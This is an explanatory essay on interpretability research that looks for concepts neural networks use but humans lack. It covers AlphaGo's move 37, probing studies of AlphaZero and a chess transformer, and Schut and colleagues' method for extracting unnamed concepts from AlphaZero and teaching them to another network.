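# Discovering machine concepts that humans have no words for, from AlphaZero to language models

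## What it means for a machine to have a concept humans lack

During training, a neural network develops its own ways of telling one situation from another. Some match ideas people already have, such as "the king is exposed" in chess. Others may have no word in any human language, and a small group of researchers is trying to find those and teach them to people.

Their standard example comes from Go, a board game in which two players place black and white stones on a grid to surround territory. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles, in four of five games in Seoul. At move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a "shoulder hit", a stone set diagonally against an enemy stone, on the fifth line from the edge. Players knew the shape but normally used it closer to the edge, and some professional commentators thought the move was a mistake. Lee needed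 nearly 15 minutes to reply. He later said, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative," according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page.

AlphaGo had first learned from games between human experts, so it could estimate what a human would play. Google Arts & Culture quotes Fan Hui, a professional whom AlphaGo had beaten five months earlier, as saying that the program calculated a one in ten thousand chance of a human choosing move 37. Michael Redmond, the professional who gave the English commentary, told the American Go E-Journal during the match that the move was at the edge of what the program was searching, but became its first choice after it examined the play that could follow.

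Nobody has stated the idea behind move 37, if there is one. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, write that the general concept is "yet to be understood". It may be impossible to put into words. In the LessWrong discussion *what was so great about move 37*, the main developer of KataGo, a later and stronger Go program, points out that the move involves no sharp tactics to calculate. A player picks it only on a feeling that the resulting shapes will be good to have 50 or 100 moves later. The developer doubts that anyone could explain that in a useful way.

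Move 37 is also less remarkable than its fame suggests. *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026), by DeepMind's chief executive, calls it decisive because a hundred or so moves later the stone stood exactly where AlphaGo needed it. KataGo's developer disagrees, partly because modern programs rate the position about the same before and after the move, though a good move normally leaves a strong program's rating unchanged. The developer's stronger evidence is that AlphaGo had other moves about equally good. *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (AI Sensei, 2019) ran KataGo over the game and found that KataGo would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move. So move 37 is good evidence that a program can play well in a way professionals did not expect, but much weaker evidence that the program had one particular idea that people lacked. Testing for that requires a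 stricter notion of "idea".

### Concepts, activations and probes

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) define a concept as "a unit of knowledge" in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. "Knowledge" means that it helps with some task, and "unit" means that it contains nothing irrelevant. In their example, someone who understands what a beak is can use that concept to identify birds. They test whether something is a concept by teaching it to another learner and seeing whether the learner gets better at the task. The learner can be a person or a second program, so a pattern that no human could learn would still count if another network could learn it and improve. In what follows, a machine concept is any concept that a network uses, whether or not people share it.

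If a network uses a concept, its internal numbers should contain some trace of it. A network processes its input in layers, and for each input, a layer produces a list of numbers called its activation. Researchers commonly assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these activations. They represent that direction as a list of the same length, called the concept vector.

A toy case shows the arithmetic. Suppose a layer produces only four numbers. For chess position A the activation is (2, 0, 1, 3), for position B it is (1, 4, 2, 0), and the concept vector is (0, −1, 0, 2). To measure how strongly A shows the concept, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results:

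(2 × 0) + (0 × −1) + (1 × 0) + (3 × 2) = 6

The same sum for B is −4, so A shows the concept and B does not. Mathematicians call this sum the dot product or inner product. One of the late layers that Schut and colleagues studied has 16,384 numbers instead of four, but the calculation is the same.

The usual way to get a concept vector is to train a probe. Someone collects a few thousand positions, labels each one (White is in check, or is not), and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to predict the label from a layer's activation. The fitted weights are the concept vector. If the probe also predicts well on positions it wasn't fitted to, the layer carries the information. Because people supply the labels, a probe can find only concepts that someone thought to label.

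Schut and colleagues acknowledge that treating concepts as directions is a strong assumption. It is supported by linear probes, which have found a wide range of complex concepts in many different networks. However, any method that looks for directions would miss a concept that a network stores in some other form.

### How AlphaZero works

The most detailed search for new machine concepts so far used AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that plays chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. AlphaZero consists of a neural network and a search procedure, and the later experiments use both.

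AlphaGo had two separate networks. According to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player*, a policy network cut down the number of moves to consider, and a value network predicted the chance that a position would lead to a win. AlphaZero merges them into one policy-value network, which takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and a single number for the expected result.

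The search, which goes by the name of Monte Carlo tree search, uses these outputs to look ahead. It starts from the position on the board and follows one line of play. At every step along the line it takes the move with the highest score on this formula:

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through the move, and P is the probability the network initially gave the move. N counts the visits to the current position, n counts how often the search has tried this move from it, and c sets the weight of the second term. That term gives a large bonus to a promising move the search has hardly tried, and the bonus shrinks with each try. When the line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search includes that value in the average for each move that led there. The search then starts another line from the top. In match play,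 AlphaZero makes the move the search has tried most often after many such passes.

The search tries a move with a very small P only a few times at first. If those tries go well, the move's Q rises and the search returns to it, which is roughly what Redmond described for AlphaGo's move 37.

Schut and colleagues call a sequence of future moves in this search a rollout. For any position, the search produces a preferred rollout and others that it rates lower. They extract unnamed concepts by comparing the preferred rollout with the lower-rated ones, because some concepts are part of a plan and do not show in any single position.

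AlphaZero's training used no human games. It started with the rules and a network with random settings, and played against itself. Training adjusted the network's move probabilities towards the moves that the search had favoured, and its value estimates towards the actual results. A better network improved the search, which in turn gave the network better training targets. Hassabis writes that AlphaZero mastered chess within hours, and it went on to beat the best specialised chess programs of the time. Any human chess idea found in the network was therefore not copied from people, and nothing in the training favoured the human way of reading a position.

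A machine can play better than any human without having concepts that humans lack. Schut and colleagues list three possible sources of superhuman play, which are computing power, new ways of reasoning over knowledge that people already have, and knowledge that people do not have. They set the first aside and call the other two together "superhuman knowledge". But the line between computing power and knowledge can shift from one program to another. AlphaGo initially gave move 37 a low probability and chose it only after searching ahead. A recent KataGo network gives the move a probability of about 25 per cent before any search, according to its developer. The two probabilities are not strictly comparable, since AlphaGo's was an estimate of human play and KataGo learned from its own games. Still, AlphaGo needed search to find a move that KataGo's network more or less identifies without it.

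### What machines represent and what people represent

Most of this work relies on a diagram by Been Kim, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-authored both the chess study and the paper on vocabulary. The diagram has two overlapping circles. H contains humans' concepts, knowledge and the abilities that come with them, and M contains a machine's. The overlap, M∩H, is what both have, H−M is what only humans have, and M−H is what only the machine has. Schut and colleagues put move 37 in M−H.

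They also use the picture to argue that most research on the insides of networks deals only with the overlap, because it starts from human concepts and looks for them in the machine. Chess players who study AlphaZero's games do much the same. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, gives the example of AlphaZero's tendency to push pawns at the edges of the board. People spotted that habit by reading the games, and they could describe it because they already had words for pawns and flanks.

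The circles are a simplification. Hewitt and colleagues expect that even concepts that seem to lie in the overlap would, on careful inspection, differ between people and machines. They mention a single unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. OpenAI named it the "sentiment neuron", and readers may assume from the name that the unit responds to what people mean by sentiment, although researchers had shown only a fairly good correlation.

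Defining H requires deciding whose concepts it contains, because an idea that is new to a club player may be routine for a world champion. Schut and colleagues therefore compare AlphaZero with grandmasters, the strongest human players. H also grows over time. Go professionals have practised against programs since 2016, and KataGo's developer thinks some of them may now have a feeling for moves like move 37, mostly from that practice rather than from reasons they could put into words.

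### Three ways to be outside human vocabulary

That last possibility shows why the phrase "outside human vocabulary" is too loose. It covers at least three situations that need different remedies.

In the mildest cases, people have the idea and merely lack a word for it. Hewitt and colleagues give the examples of the Dutch *gezelligheid*, a warm and sociable cosiness, and the Korean *jeong*, an affection that grows only with time and shared experience. An English speaker can understand either one after a sentence of explanation. Hewitt and colleagues concede that it may always be possible to describe such an idea in existing words, but argue that a long description is clumsy to use. Without the word "house", for example, it would be hard to form "houseboat" or "courthouse". They propose coining new words and training language models on them.

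In other cases, people lack the idea itself but could acquire it. Schut and colleagues suggested in 2023 that AlphaZero's knowledge may go beyond what humans know but is "ultimately not beyond human grasp". They drew on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's zone of proximal development, which covers what a learner cannot yet do alone but can do with help. World champions are the people most likely to have AlphaZero's ideas within that zone, so the researchers recruited them as pupils. The researchers taught them through example positions without descriptions, so an idea could in principle pass from machine to person without being named.

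Finally, there may be concepts that people cannot learn at all. The closest case in Hewitt and colleagues is the adversarial example, an input with a small change that means nothing to a person but drastically changes what the network does. A single odd word in a prompt can have this effect on a language model. Hewitt and colleagues say that humans will not be able to reason about such cases, but their evidence is that nobody has done so yet, and somebody still might. The same difficulty will come up whenever teaching fails, because the lessons may have been bad, too short, or aimed at the wrong pupil. Only success would settle whether the concept is learnable.

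### The safety question and three kinds of test

People who check whether an AI system is safe generally have to say what they are looking for, and they do so in human terms, such as deception or instructions for making a weapon. If a system can rely on concepts that people lack, it might also fail because of one. Whether a check phrased in human terms would reveal such a failure depends largely on the kind of check. The example of a restaurant kitchen that may be making its customers ill helps define three useful terms.

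An outcome check evaluates what a system does by a result that people can state. For a restaurant kitchen, that means counting how many diners fall ill. The count can show that something is wrong even if nobody has heard of bacteria. In chess or Go, the simplest outcome check is whether the program lost the game.

A named-concept check looks inside the system for something that people specified in advance. A probe for a labelled concept is one example. The check is like a kitchen inspector swabbing the worktops to test for salmonella. The inspector can get the result before anyone eats, but a clean result is evidence only about salmonella.

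In a discovery search, researchers also look inside the machine, but they don't specify in advance what they are looking for. Similarly, a laboratory could sequence all the DNA on the swab and sort the fragments into groups, including groups that match no known organism. The laboratory would then have detected something in the kitchen without yet knowing what it was or whether it had made anyone ill.

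## Probing studies that look for human concepts in chess networks

Before anyone tried to extract new concepts from AlphaZero, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), a team mostly from DeepMind and Google, tested whether its network had learned human ones. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, they trained probes for many human chess concepts. Other researchers had already found human-like concepts in image classifiers and language models, but those networks learned from pictures and text that people had made. AlphaZero was a stricter test because it trained only on its own games.

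This study defined a concept as a function that takes a chess position and returns a number. The definition is looser than the one Schut and colleagues later adopted, because the function need not help anyone play. A longer preprint, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), lists 93 functions from the evaluation code of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and 116 that the researchers wrote themselves. Stockfish's "material" function adds up the values of the pieces. Its "king safety" function depends on which enemy pieces attack the squares around the king, how well pawns shelter it, and several other things. Most of the researchers' own functions are narrower, such as one for whether a player has a pawn pinned to the king.

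The team drew 100,000 human games at random from the ChessBase archive and computed every concept for the positions in them. They fitted a separate linear probe for each concept, at each of the network's 20 layers and at many points during its million-step training run. They trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions, with a penalty that pushed most of its weights to zero, and tested it on 30,000 others. The scores show which concepts could be read from the network, at which layer, and when in training.

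For concepts that take a range of values, the score is r², the share of the variation in the concept that the probe accounts for. A perfect probe scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts, the team rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. They also ran the probes on the raw board and on an untrained network to see what training had added.

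### Which concepts the probes found

For most concepts, probe scores stayed low until about 32,000 training steps and then rose quickly. Within the trained network, they rose over roughly the first ten layers and then levelled off. The most demanding concept was Stockfish's total score, its overall evaluation of the position. From 64,000 steps onwards, probes predicted it with an r² above 0.75 after ten layers. The probes also did well on whether a player could capture the enemy queen and whether the opponent was threatening mate in one. Accuracy on the mate threat kept rising in later layers, which suggests that the network does some looking ahead even without the search.

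The probes did less well on other concepts. They never predicted Stockfish's score for threats very accurately, and they did worst on concepts about pawns. One pawn concept, the number of a player's pawns on squares of the same colour as that player's only bishop, had low scores even at their peak. A few concepts stayed near zero throughout. These low scores don't show that the network lacked the concepts. There are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces, so a pawn concept may need more of the layer's numbers than the penalty on the probe's weights allows.

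In well-trained networks, the probe scores for threats, material and "imbalance" peaked in early layers and fell sharply in later ones. Imbalance is Stockfish's score for the mix of piece types, which includes a bonus for a pair of bishops, for instance. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network either uses the information about these concepts and then discards it, or re-encodes it in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

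The probes' mistakes could also be informative. The team looked at the positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In 12 of them, the probe favoured White much more than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function doesn't need to account for such captures because its search plays them out. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to anticipate some of what follows.

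### Kramnik on the games and openings

Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007 and a co-author, studied AlphaZero's games instead of its activations. The team saved copies of AlphaZero after 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 training steps and matched each against the next. The 32,000-step copy won all 100 games against the 16,000-step copy but lost to the 64,000-step copy by 79 wins to 1, with 20 draws. Kramnik commented on the games before seeing the other results. He thought that the earliest copy had only a crude grasp of what pieces are worth, that the next step up brought a better understanding of king safety, and that the last brought a much better sense of which attacks would succeed.

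His order agrees with a separate calculation, in which the team predicted the network's estimate of the game's result from six of Stockfish's scores and tracked the weight of each score during training. Material gained weight early, while king safety, mobility and threats had substantial weight only from about 32,000 training steps.

Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero learned tactics before long-term positional play. To test this, he chose ten sharp opening lines and ten quiet ones, and the team had copies from successive stages of training play 1,000 games from each set. Between 32,000 and 64,000 training steps, AlphaZero gained 365 Elo points in the sharp lines and 343 in the quiet ones. Between 64,000 and 128,000 steps, it gained 152 and 123. The differences support his idea but are small, and the team calls the evidence circumstantial.

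AlphaZero's openings developed differently from human ones. Recorded human play began with an overwhelming preference for advancing the king's pawn two squares and broadened over five centuries, whereas AlphaZero started with all 20 first moves about equally likely and narrowed them down. Its choices also varied between training runs. Against the Ruy Lopez, an old and heavily studied opening, two runs gave about 90 per cent of the probability to the Berlin Defence, which Kramnik had made fashionable at the top level. Two others gave almost as much to the traditional pawn move, 3...a6. Many players today consider the two replies equally good, so training had no single natural endpoint.

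### What a good score leaves open

A high score on new positions shows that a simple formula can recover the named concept from a layer. The comparison with the raw board matters because the board already contains all the information about a position, and training can only make some of it easier to extract.

A probe's score doesn't show that the network has the concept itself. The network might track something else that usually accompanies the concept, and McGrath and colleagues accept that probing cannot distinguish the two. The score also doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe reads. For example, probes could read imbalance from early layers, but imbalance received almost no weight in predicting AlphaZero's evaluation.

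To test whether a network uses a concept, researchers have to change its activations and see whether its play changes. This is hard to do cleanly because chess concepts are entangled and an artificial change may produce an activation that no real position would. Some later studies have managed it. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) combined such interventions with a method that splits a network's computation into sparse parts. They studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's principles, and a detailed case study revealed pathways that correspond to tactical considerations a person can follow and check. Jenner and others (2024) also studied Leela's internals in *Evidence of learned look-ahead in a chess-playing neural network*. According to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers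 in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), they found a learned look-ahead computation and components specific to particular pieces.

A probe also gives no information about the rest of the activation. In the four-number example above, the concept vector gave zero weight to the first and third numbers, so these could take any value without changing the reading. McGrath and colleagues made a first attempt at decomposing AlphaZero's activations without labels. Most of what they found in the later layers remains unexplained, so a search for unlabelled concepts has the most to look for there.

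### Human concepts in a chess transformer

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) drew a much stronger conclusion about later layers. They probed a 270-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) had trained it for *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* to imitate Stockfish 16's evaluations. It plays at grandmaster level against humans in fast online games without search.

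Lomasov and colleagues chose six strategic concepts, such as control of the centre and the knight outpost (a knight protected by a pawn deep in enemy territory). They took labelled positions from the 1,500 in the Strategic Test Suite and tried three kinds of probe at layers 2, 5, 10 and 15. In the early layers, the best probes reached about 85 per cent accuracy. By layer 15, accuracy for most concepts had fallen to between 50 and 65 per cent, where guessing would give about 50.

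They then used Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row and so makes memorised openings useless. Strong players labelled 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each concept. The table gives the accuracy of the most successful probe, trained on standard positions and tested on both standard and Chess960 positions.

| Concept | Standard chess (%) | Chess960 (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
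| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7 | 74.6 | 11.1 |
| Advance of the f, g and h pawns | 84.6 | 75.8 | 8.8 |
| Knight outposts | 83.6 | 72.4 | 11.2 |
| Advance of the a, b and c pawns | 83.3 | 76.5 | 6.8 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3 | 71.3 | 7.1 |
| Centre control | 77.2 | 72.9 | 4.3 |

Lomasov and colleagues describe the drop as 10 to 20 per cent and conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. In their own figures, however, the drops across all three probes range from about 1 to 12 points, and only 4 of the 18 are 10 points or more.

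Even a large drop would be hard to interpret, because Chess960 positions are new to both the probe and the network. The probe may have learned to detect a pattern that merely accompanies the concept in standard positions. Training new probes on Chess960 positions alone should help, but 240 positions are very few for an activation of 1,024 numbers, and the results were mixed.

Other evidence also counts against simple memorisation. Ruoss and colleagues point out that almost every new game soon reaches positions the network has never seen. Only 1.33 per cent of their test puzzles started from a position in the training data, and the network solved over 95 per cent of the puzzles. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a separate network of the same size and let it play Chess960. Its moves were legal 99.36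 per cent of the time, and its rating on the Lichess website was 1571, against 1550 in standard chess. But human opponents also lose their memorised openings in Chess960, so the ratings overstate how well the network adapted. Its strategy carried over only in part, since it fell from third of six players in standard chess to fifth in Chess960 when it played weakened versions of Stockfish, which search afresh in every position.

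### Are the deep layers alien?

Lomasov and colleagues summarize the fall across layers as "early layers think like humans, late layers think like aliens". At least three less dramatic explanations fit the same numbers.

The network may discard the information after using it. Ruoss and colleagues describe a version that takes a position and a candidate move and estimates the winning chances after that move. Lomasov and colleagues report an input length that matches this version. Ruoss and colleagues also give the network 16 layers, not the 18 that Lomasov and colleagues state, which would put layer 15 at or next to the end. Estimating how good the move is in the last layers does not obviously require a separate record that the board contains a knight outpost. AlphaZero's scores for material and imbalance fade in a similar way, even though material is a familiar human concept.

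The information may also survive in a form the probes could not detect. The network keeps a separate activation for each of the 79 symbols in its input, and the two linear probes used only the activation for the last symbol. The third probe was a small neural network that used all 79, so it could in principle detect concepts that were spread across the input or encoded non-linearly. Its accuracy also fell with depth, but the probe was not good enough for this to count against the explanation.

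However, the small network was the weakest of the three probes, even on standard chess. It scored 62 per cent on knight outposts, while the simplest linear probe scored 80. Lomasov and colleagues take this as a sign that information across the whole input is organised in an increasingly alien way. But under the formula in their appendix, the small network could reproduce the linear probe by using only the last symbol, so its lower score is probably due to too little data or poor training.

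The study also lacks the baselines that McGrath and colleagues used. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), which probes an AlphaZero network for the board game Hex, uses a different baseline. The paper applies the same random rearrangement to the cells of every board, trains the same probes on the scrambled boards, and counts only the accuracy above that control. Without a similar control, 85 per cent at layer 2 could mean little more than that the positions of the pieces are still easy to read there. The early layers would then look human because they are close to the board input.

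Lomasov and colleagues also claim that the network becomes less human-like as it becomes more capable. But they compared layers of one finished network, and a layer's depth doesn't measure how well the network plays. McGrath and colleagues followed a network as it improved and found that most human concepts became easier to read, with the exceptions already mentioned. The deep layers could still contain strange concepts, but six labels that become harder to read there are very weak evidence for them.

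### When two datasets disagree

Results of this kind also depend on which examples the researchers use. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained the same image classifier using two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. One method they tried labels each unit in the network with the concept it responds to most. Of 123 units, 60 received very different labels from the two collections. For example, one unit was labelled a pool-table detector using ADE20k and a horse detector using Pascal.

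Ramaswamy and colleagues also trained vectors for 32 concepts on each of the two image collections, Pascal and ADE20k. The vectors separated examples well within their own collection, but the two vectors for the same concept pointed in almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.08 (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation). The researchers suspect this is because the collections differ in content. Dogs, for example, appear in 12 per cent of Pascal images and 0.5 per cent of ADE20k images, so a "dog" vector can draw on different surroundings in each.

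In a network with thousands of numbers per layer, many directions may separate the same examples, so a low similarity between two vectors does not prove that either is wrong. But it does mean that a good test score is not enough to identify one direction as the network's own version of the concept. This problem could affect both chess studies. McGrath and colleagues repeated their probes on a second training run of AlphaZero and got similar scores, but they took all their positions from human games. A probe that works on those positions may fail on positions that only a program would reach.

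## Extracting unnamed concepts from AlphaZero

Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's preferences to search for concepts without the labels that a probe needs. If the activations along its preferred rollout contain something that those along inferior rollouts lack, that difference may explain the choice, and nobody has to name it in advance.

A layer with 16,384 numbers has infinitely many possible directions, most of them meaningless. Schut and colleagues therefore generate many candidate vectors and discard nearly all of them. They keep a candidate only if another network can learn from it and it fits AlphaZero's games better than human games.

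### Choosing positions and rollouts

AlphaZero's games contain many moves that any strong player would find. To find less obvious ones, the researchers compared two versions of AlphaZero that were 75 Elo points apart and kept the positions where they chose different moves. With that gap, the stronger version should score about 61 per cent in a match against the weaker one. Any concepts that only the stronger version uses presumably emerged late in training, and the researchers expect such concepts to be complex and possibly new to people.

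Two versions can also disagree because two moves are about equally good, so the next step removes some of these cases. For each position, the researchers run AlphaZero's search and compare the preferred rollout with one that has a lower estimated value or fewer visits. If the values and visit counts are similar, they discard the pair, because AlphaZero may have chosen more or less arbitrarily.

AlphaZero can prefer a rollout because it increases something, such as the activity of its pieces, or because it avoids something, such as the loss of a piece. Chess players call such preventive play prophylaxis. The method handles it with the same mathematics but reverses the inequality.

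One of their examples shows why they look at sequences of moves. White's queen and rooks are ready to attack Black's weakened king on f8, and most players would do so by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead plays its queen to c1 and begins moving its pieces to the other side of the board. This takes pressure off Black's king and gives Black plenty of time to respond, yet AlphaZero's search finds no other plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

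### Solving for the concept vector

Let z⁺ be the activation at some step of the preferred rollout, and z⁻ the activation at the same step of the inferior one. The researchers look for a concept vector v that satisfies this condition at every step:

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

The preferred rollout must show the concept at least as strongly as the inferior one at every step. If the concept matters only for the player making the plan, the condition applies only at every second step. The condition depends only on the difference z⁺ − z⁻, so anything the two rollouts have in common cancels out.

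Many vectors satisfy the condition. The researchers choose the one with the smallest L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Minimising this sum tends to make most entries exactly zero, which is how they make the concept a "unit" of knowledge. The problem is also convex, so an optimiser cannot get stuck at a solution that is better than its neighbours but worse than one further away.

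As printed, though, the problem has a useless solution in which every entry of v is zero. Both sides of the inequality are then zero, so the condition holds, and no vector has a smaller norm. Any other vector that satisfies the condition would still satisfy it at half the size. Something must therefore fix the vector's size, such as a requirement that the preferred rollout win by a margin of at least 1. In the appendix to their preprint, Schut and colleagues name the optimisation software, a Python library called cvxpy, but give no margin or other rule that fixes the size. They presumably used one, since they went on to work with non-zero vectors.

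A toy case shows how the method works with a margin of 1. Suppose that a layer has only two numbers and the rollouts are two steps long. The difference z⁺ − z⁻ is (2, 1) at the first step and (1, −0.5) at the second. The vector v = (a, b) must then satisfy

2a + b ≥ 1

a − 0.5b ≥ 1

with |a| + |b| as small as possible. The answer is (1, 0), which gives the preferred rollout a lead of 2 at the first step and 1 at the second. The layer's first number is higher in the preferred rollout at both steps, so it can do the job alone. The second number is higher at one step and lower at the other, and including it would only add to the norm.

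The missing rule can change the vector's direction as well as its length. If the differences are (3, 1) and (1, 2), requiring a margin of 1 at each step gives v = (0.2, 0.4), which puts most weight on the second number. If the two margins instead have to add up to 1, with neither below zero, the answer is (0.25, 0), which gives the second number no weight. Someone repeating the study with a different rule could therefore extract different concepts from the same rollouts.

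Lomasov and colleagues, who adapted the method to their chess transformer, give a formula with the same gap. Their optimiser minimises the vector's L1 norm plus the average amount by which positions without the concept outscore positions with it. This total is never negative, and the zero vector makes it zero. Since their vectors did detect concepts, the optimiser must have stopped before it reached the minimum, or their code must differ from the formula. Their code is public, so others can check whether it matches.

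A single pair of rollouts only weakly constrains v, so Schut and colleagues add inferior rollouts that branch off from the preferred one after one move, two moves and so on. These share their first moves with the preferred rollout, so they tend to differ from it in fewer irrelevant ways. The researchers hope the extra comparisons will reduce noise and make v less likely to mix several concepts.

Even so, an enormous number of vectors can satisfy the constraints. A preferred rollout of eight steps, contrasted with three inferior ones, gives at most 24 inequalities for the 16,384 unknown entries of v. If the inequalities require a margin, a vector with at most 24 non-zero entries is always enough to reach the smallest possible norm. At this stage, a candidate is only a compact way to tell one line of play from a few others. Schut and colleagues accept that many candidates will represent familiar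 concepts, or something that applies to a single position.

### Validation on labelled concepts

To check that this kind of optimisation can find real concepts, the researchers first tried it on concepts that people had already labelled, and used labels only for this check. They built the inequalities from single positions known to contain the concept, then tested whether the resulting vector also worked on other positions. They report that the method finds high-quality vectors from few examples.

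Among the preprint's results for Stockfish's scores, those for queens and for space in the endgame are weak, at about 0.3. The labels may be at fault. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, point out that both scores are zero in every position, which would leave nothing for a vector to detect.

Lomasov and colleagues' results provide an outside check on the labelled version. Of their three kinds of probe, the one adapted from Schut and colleagues was the most accurate for all six concepts. On standard chess it beat logistic regression, an ordinary linear classifier, by 4 to 7 percentage points. Combining paired comparisons with a sparse vector therefore seems to be a good way to read a concept from a layer. But those concepts had labels and were visible in single positions. Finding an unlabelled concept in a sequence of moves is harder, and these results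 don't guarantee that the method can do it.

The preprint also describes an amplification test of whether the network uses the concept, which probes do not establish. Researchers push a layer's activation towards the concept vector, run the rest of the network from the altered activation, and see whether its choice of moves shifts accordingly.

Altering a network's activations gives much better evidence of a cause than a probe's accuracy does, as Sandmann and colleagues' work on Leela Chess Zero shows. They worked out which move each of the network's layers would favour and found many puzzles that an intermediate layer solved but the final output got wrong. In a set of 8,648 such puzzles, 87.3 per cent involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced the right move with a quiet one. The researchers suspected that the last layers favoured safe play. When they altered the activations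 to counteract that preference, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles.

They could run this test because they knew what more or less "safety" should look like on the board. Nobody knows in advance what more of an unnamed concept should look like. Researchers can still amplify the vector and see whether the network plays more like the finished AlphaZero in positions where the concept should apply. But a positive result would show only that the vector is useful, not that it stands for a single idea.

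### The teachability filter

The main test of an unnamed concept is therefore whether another network can learn something from it. To get more examples of the concept for this test, Schut and colleagues run AlphaZero's search on other positions and keep those where, at every step, the preferred rollout scores at least as high along the concept vector as an inferior one. These positions, together with AlphaZero's continuations, are the concept's prototypes.

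Finding prototypes proves very little, because even a meaningless vector should have some in a large enough collection of games. At any one step, a random vector has about an even chance of favouring the preferred rollout. Successive positions in a rollout also resemble each other, so a vector that passes at one step will often pass at the next.

The student is an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved during training. A network with random settings would not work, because it couldn't learn all of chess from a few puzzles. For each concept, the researchers choose the latest saved version whose preferred move matches the finished AlphaZero's in fewer than 20 per cent of the prototypes. This student can play chess but presumably doesn't know the concept.

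They then split the prototypes at random into a training set and a test set. Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the student's move probabilities and those of the finished AlphaZero on the training prototypes. This divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Afterwards, the researchers count how often the student and AlphaZero prefer the same move on the test prototypes. The student has not trained on these, so it cannot rely on memorised answers.

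Students might improve by training on any moves from a much stronger player, even moves that don't illustrate the concept. To control for this, the researchers trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, again with AlphaZero's moves as the answers. They tested both groups on concept prototypes and on random positions.

The students trained on a concept's prototypes improved much more on that concept than the control students did. The prototypes were also efficient teaching material. After 50 passes through a small training set, these students matched AlphaZero's moves as often as versions that had gone through 10,000 to 250,000 iterations of ordinary training.

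It is less clear that the students learned the concept in particular. Students trained on prototypes also did better on random positions than students trained on random positions, so part of the gain must be general. Perhaps the prototypes have clearer plans or are simply more instructive. A stricter control would be to choose a random vector, find its prototypes in the same way, and teach those. Schut and colleagues write that a random vector would bring no improvement, but their published training curves compare the concepts only with random positions.

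The student's weakness is another reason for caution. The published curves show a version saved after 16,000 training iterations, as was the copy that Kramnik thought had only a crude grasp of what the pieces are worth. If the two are comparable, the student still had most of ordinary chess to learn and could have improved by picking up ideas that every club player knows. Teachability is therefore evidence that a concept is useful, but little evidence that it is new.

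This stage removes 97.6 per cent of the candidates. Schut and colleagues attribute the cut to the 20 per cent rule for choosing a student, but they don't report how many candidates failed because every saved version already agreed with AlphaZero too often and how many failed because the student learned nothing.

Teaching a concept to a network is also an indirect way to predict whether people can learn it. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) describes this method as a promising way to identify machine concepts that will transfer to humans. But it also raises the possibility that AI systems trained on each other's outputs will pass on strategies that are opaque to people. The teachability filter would keep those strategies too. AlphaZero's student network has the same architecture as its teacher and is an earlier version of it,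 so it has an advantage over any grandmaster in learning the teacher's concepts.

### Comparing AlphaZero's games with human games

Schut and colleagues look for novelty by comparing AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters. They ran 17,184 positions from each group of games through AlphaZero's network and calculated the rank of each group's activations in several layers. The rank is the number of independent directions in a set of activations. For example, the activations (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0) have rank 2, because the last is the sum of the other two. The researchers treat the rank as a rough proxy for the number of concepts in the games.

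| | Input | Layer 19 | Layer 20 | Layer 21 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | 730 | 7,857 | 64 | 86 | 6,544 |
| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 64 | 88 | 6,771 |
| Maximum possible | 7,616 | 16,384 | 64 | 256 | 16,384 |

In layer 19, the last layer of the network's main body, AlphaZero's games must contain at least 412 directions that the human games lack. In layer 23, which belongs to the part that chooses moves, the minimum is 227. The researchers searched for new concepts in these two layers because of these differences, and because they expected late layers to hold more complex concepts and to have more influence on the choice of move.

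AlphaZero's games tend to be longer, which could help make their positions more varied. Schut and colleagues reject greater variety as the explanation for the higher rank because the raw inputs have nearly the same rank in both sets, 728 for AlphaZero's games and 730 for human games.

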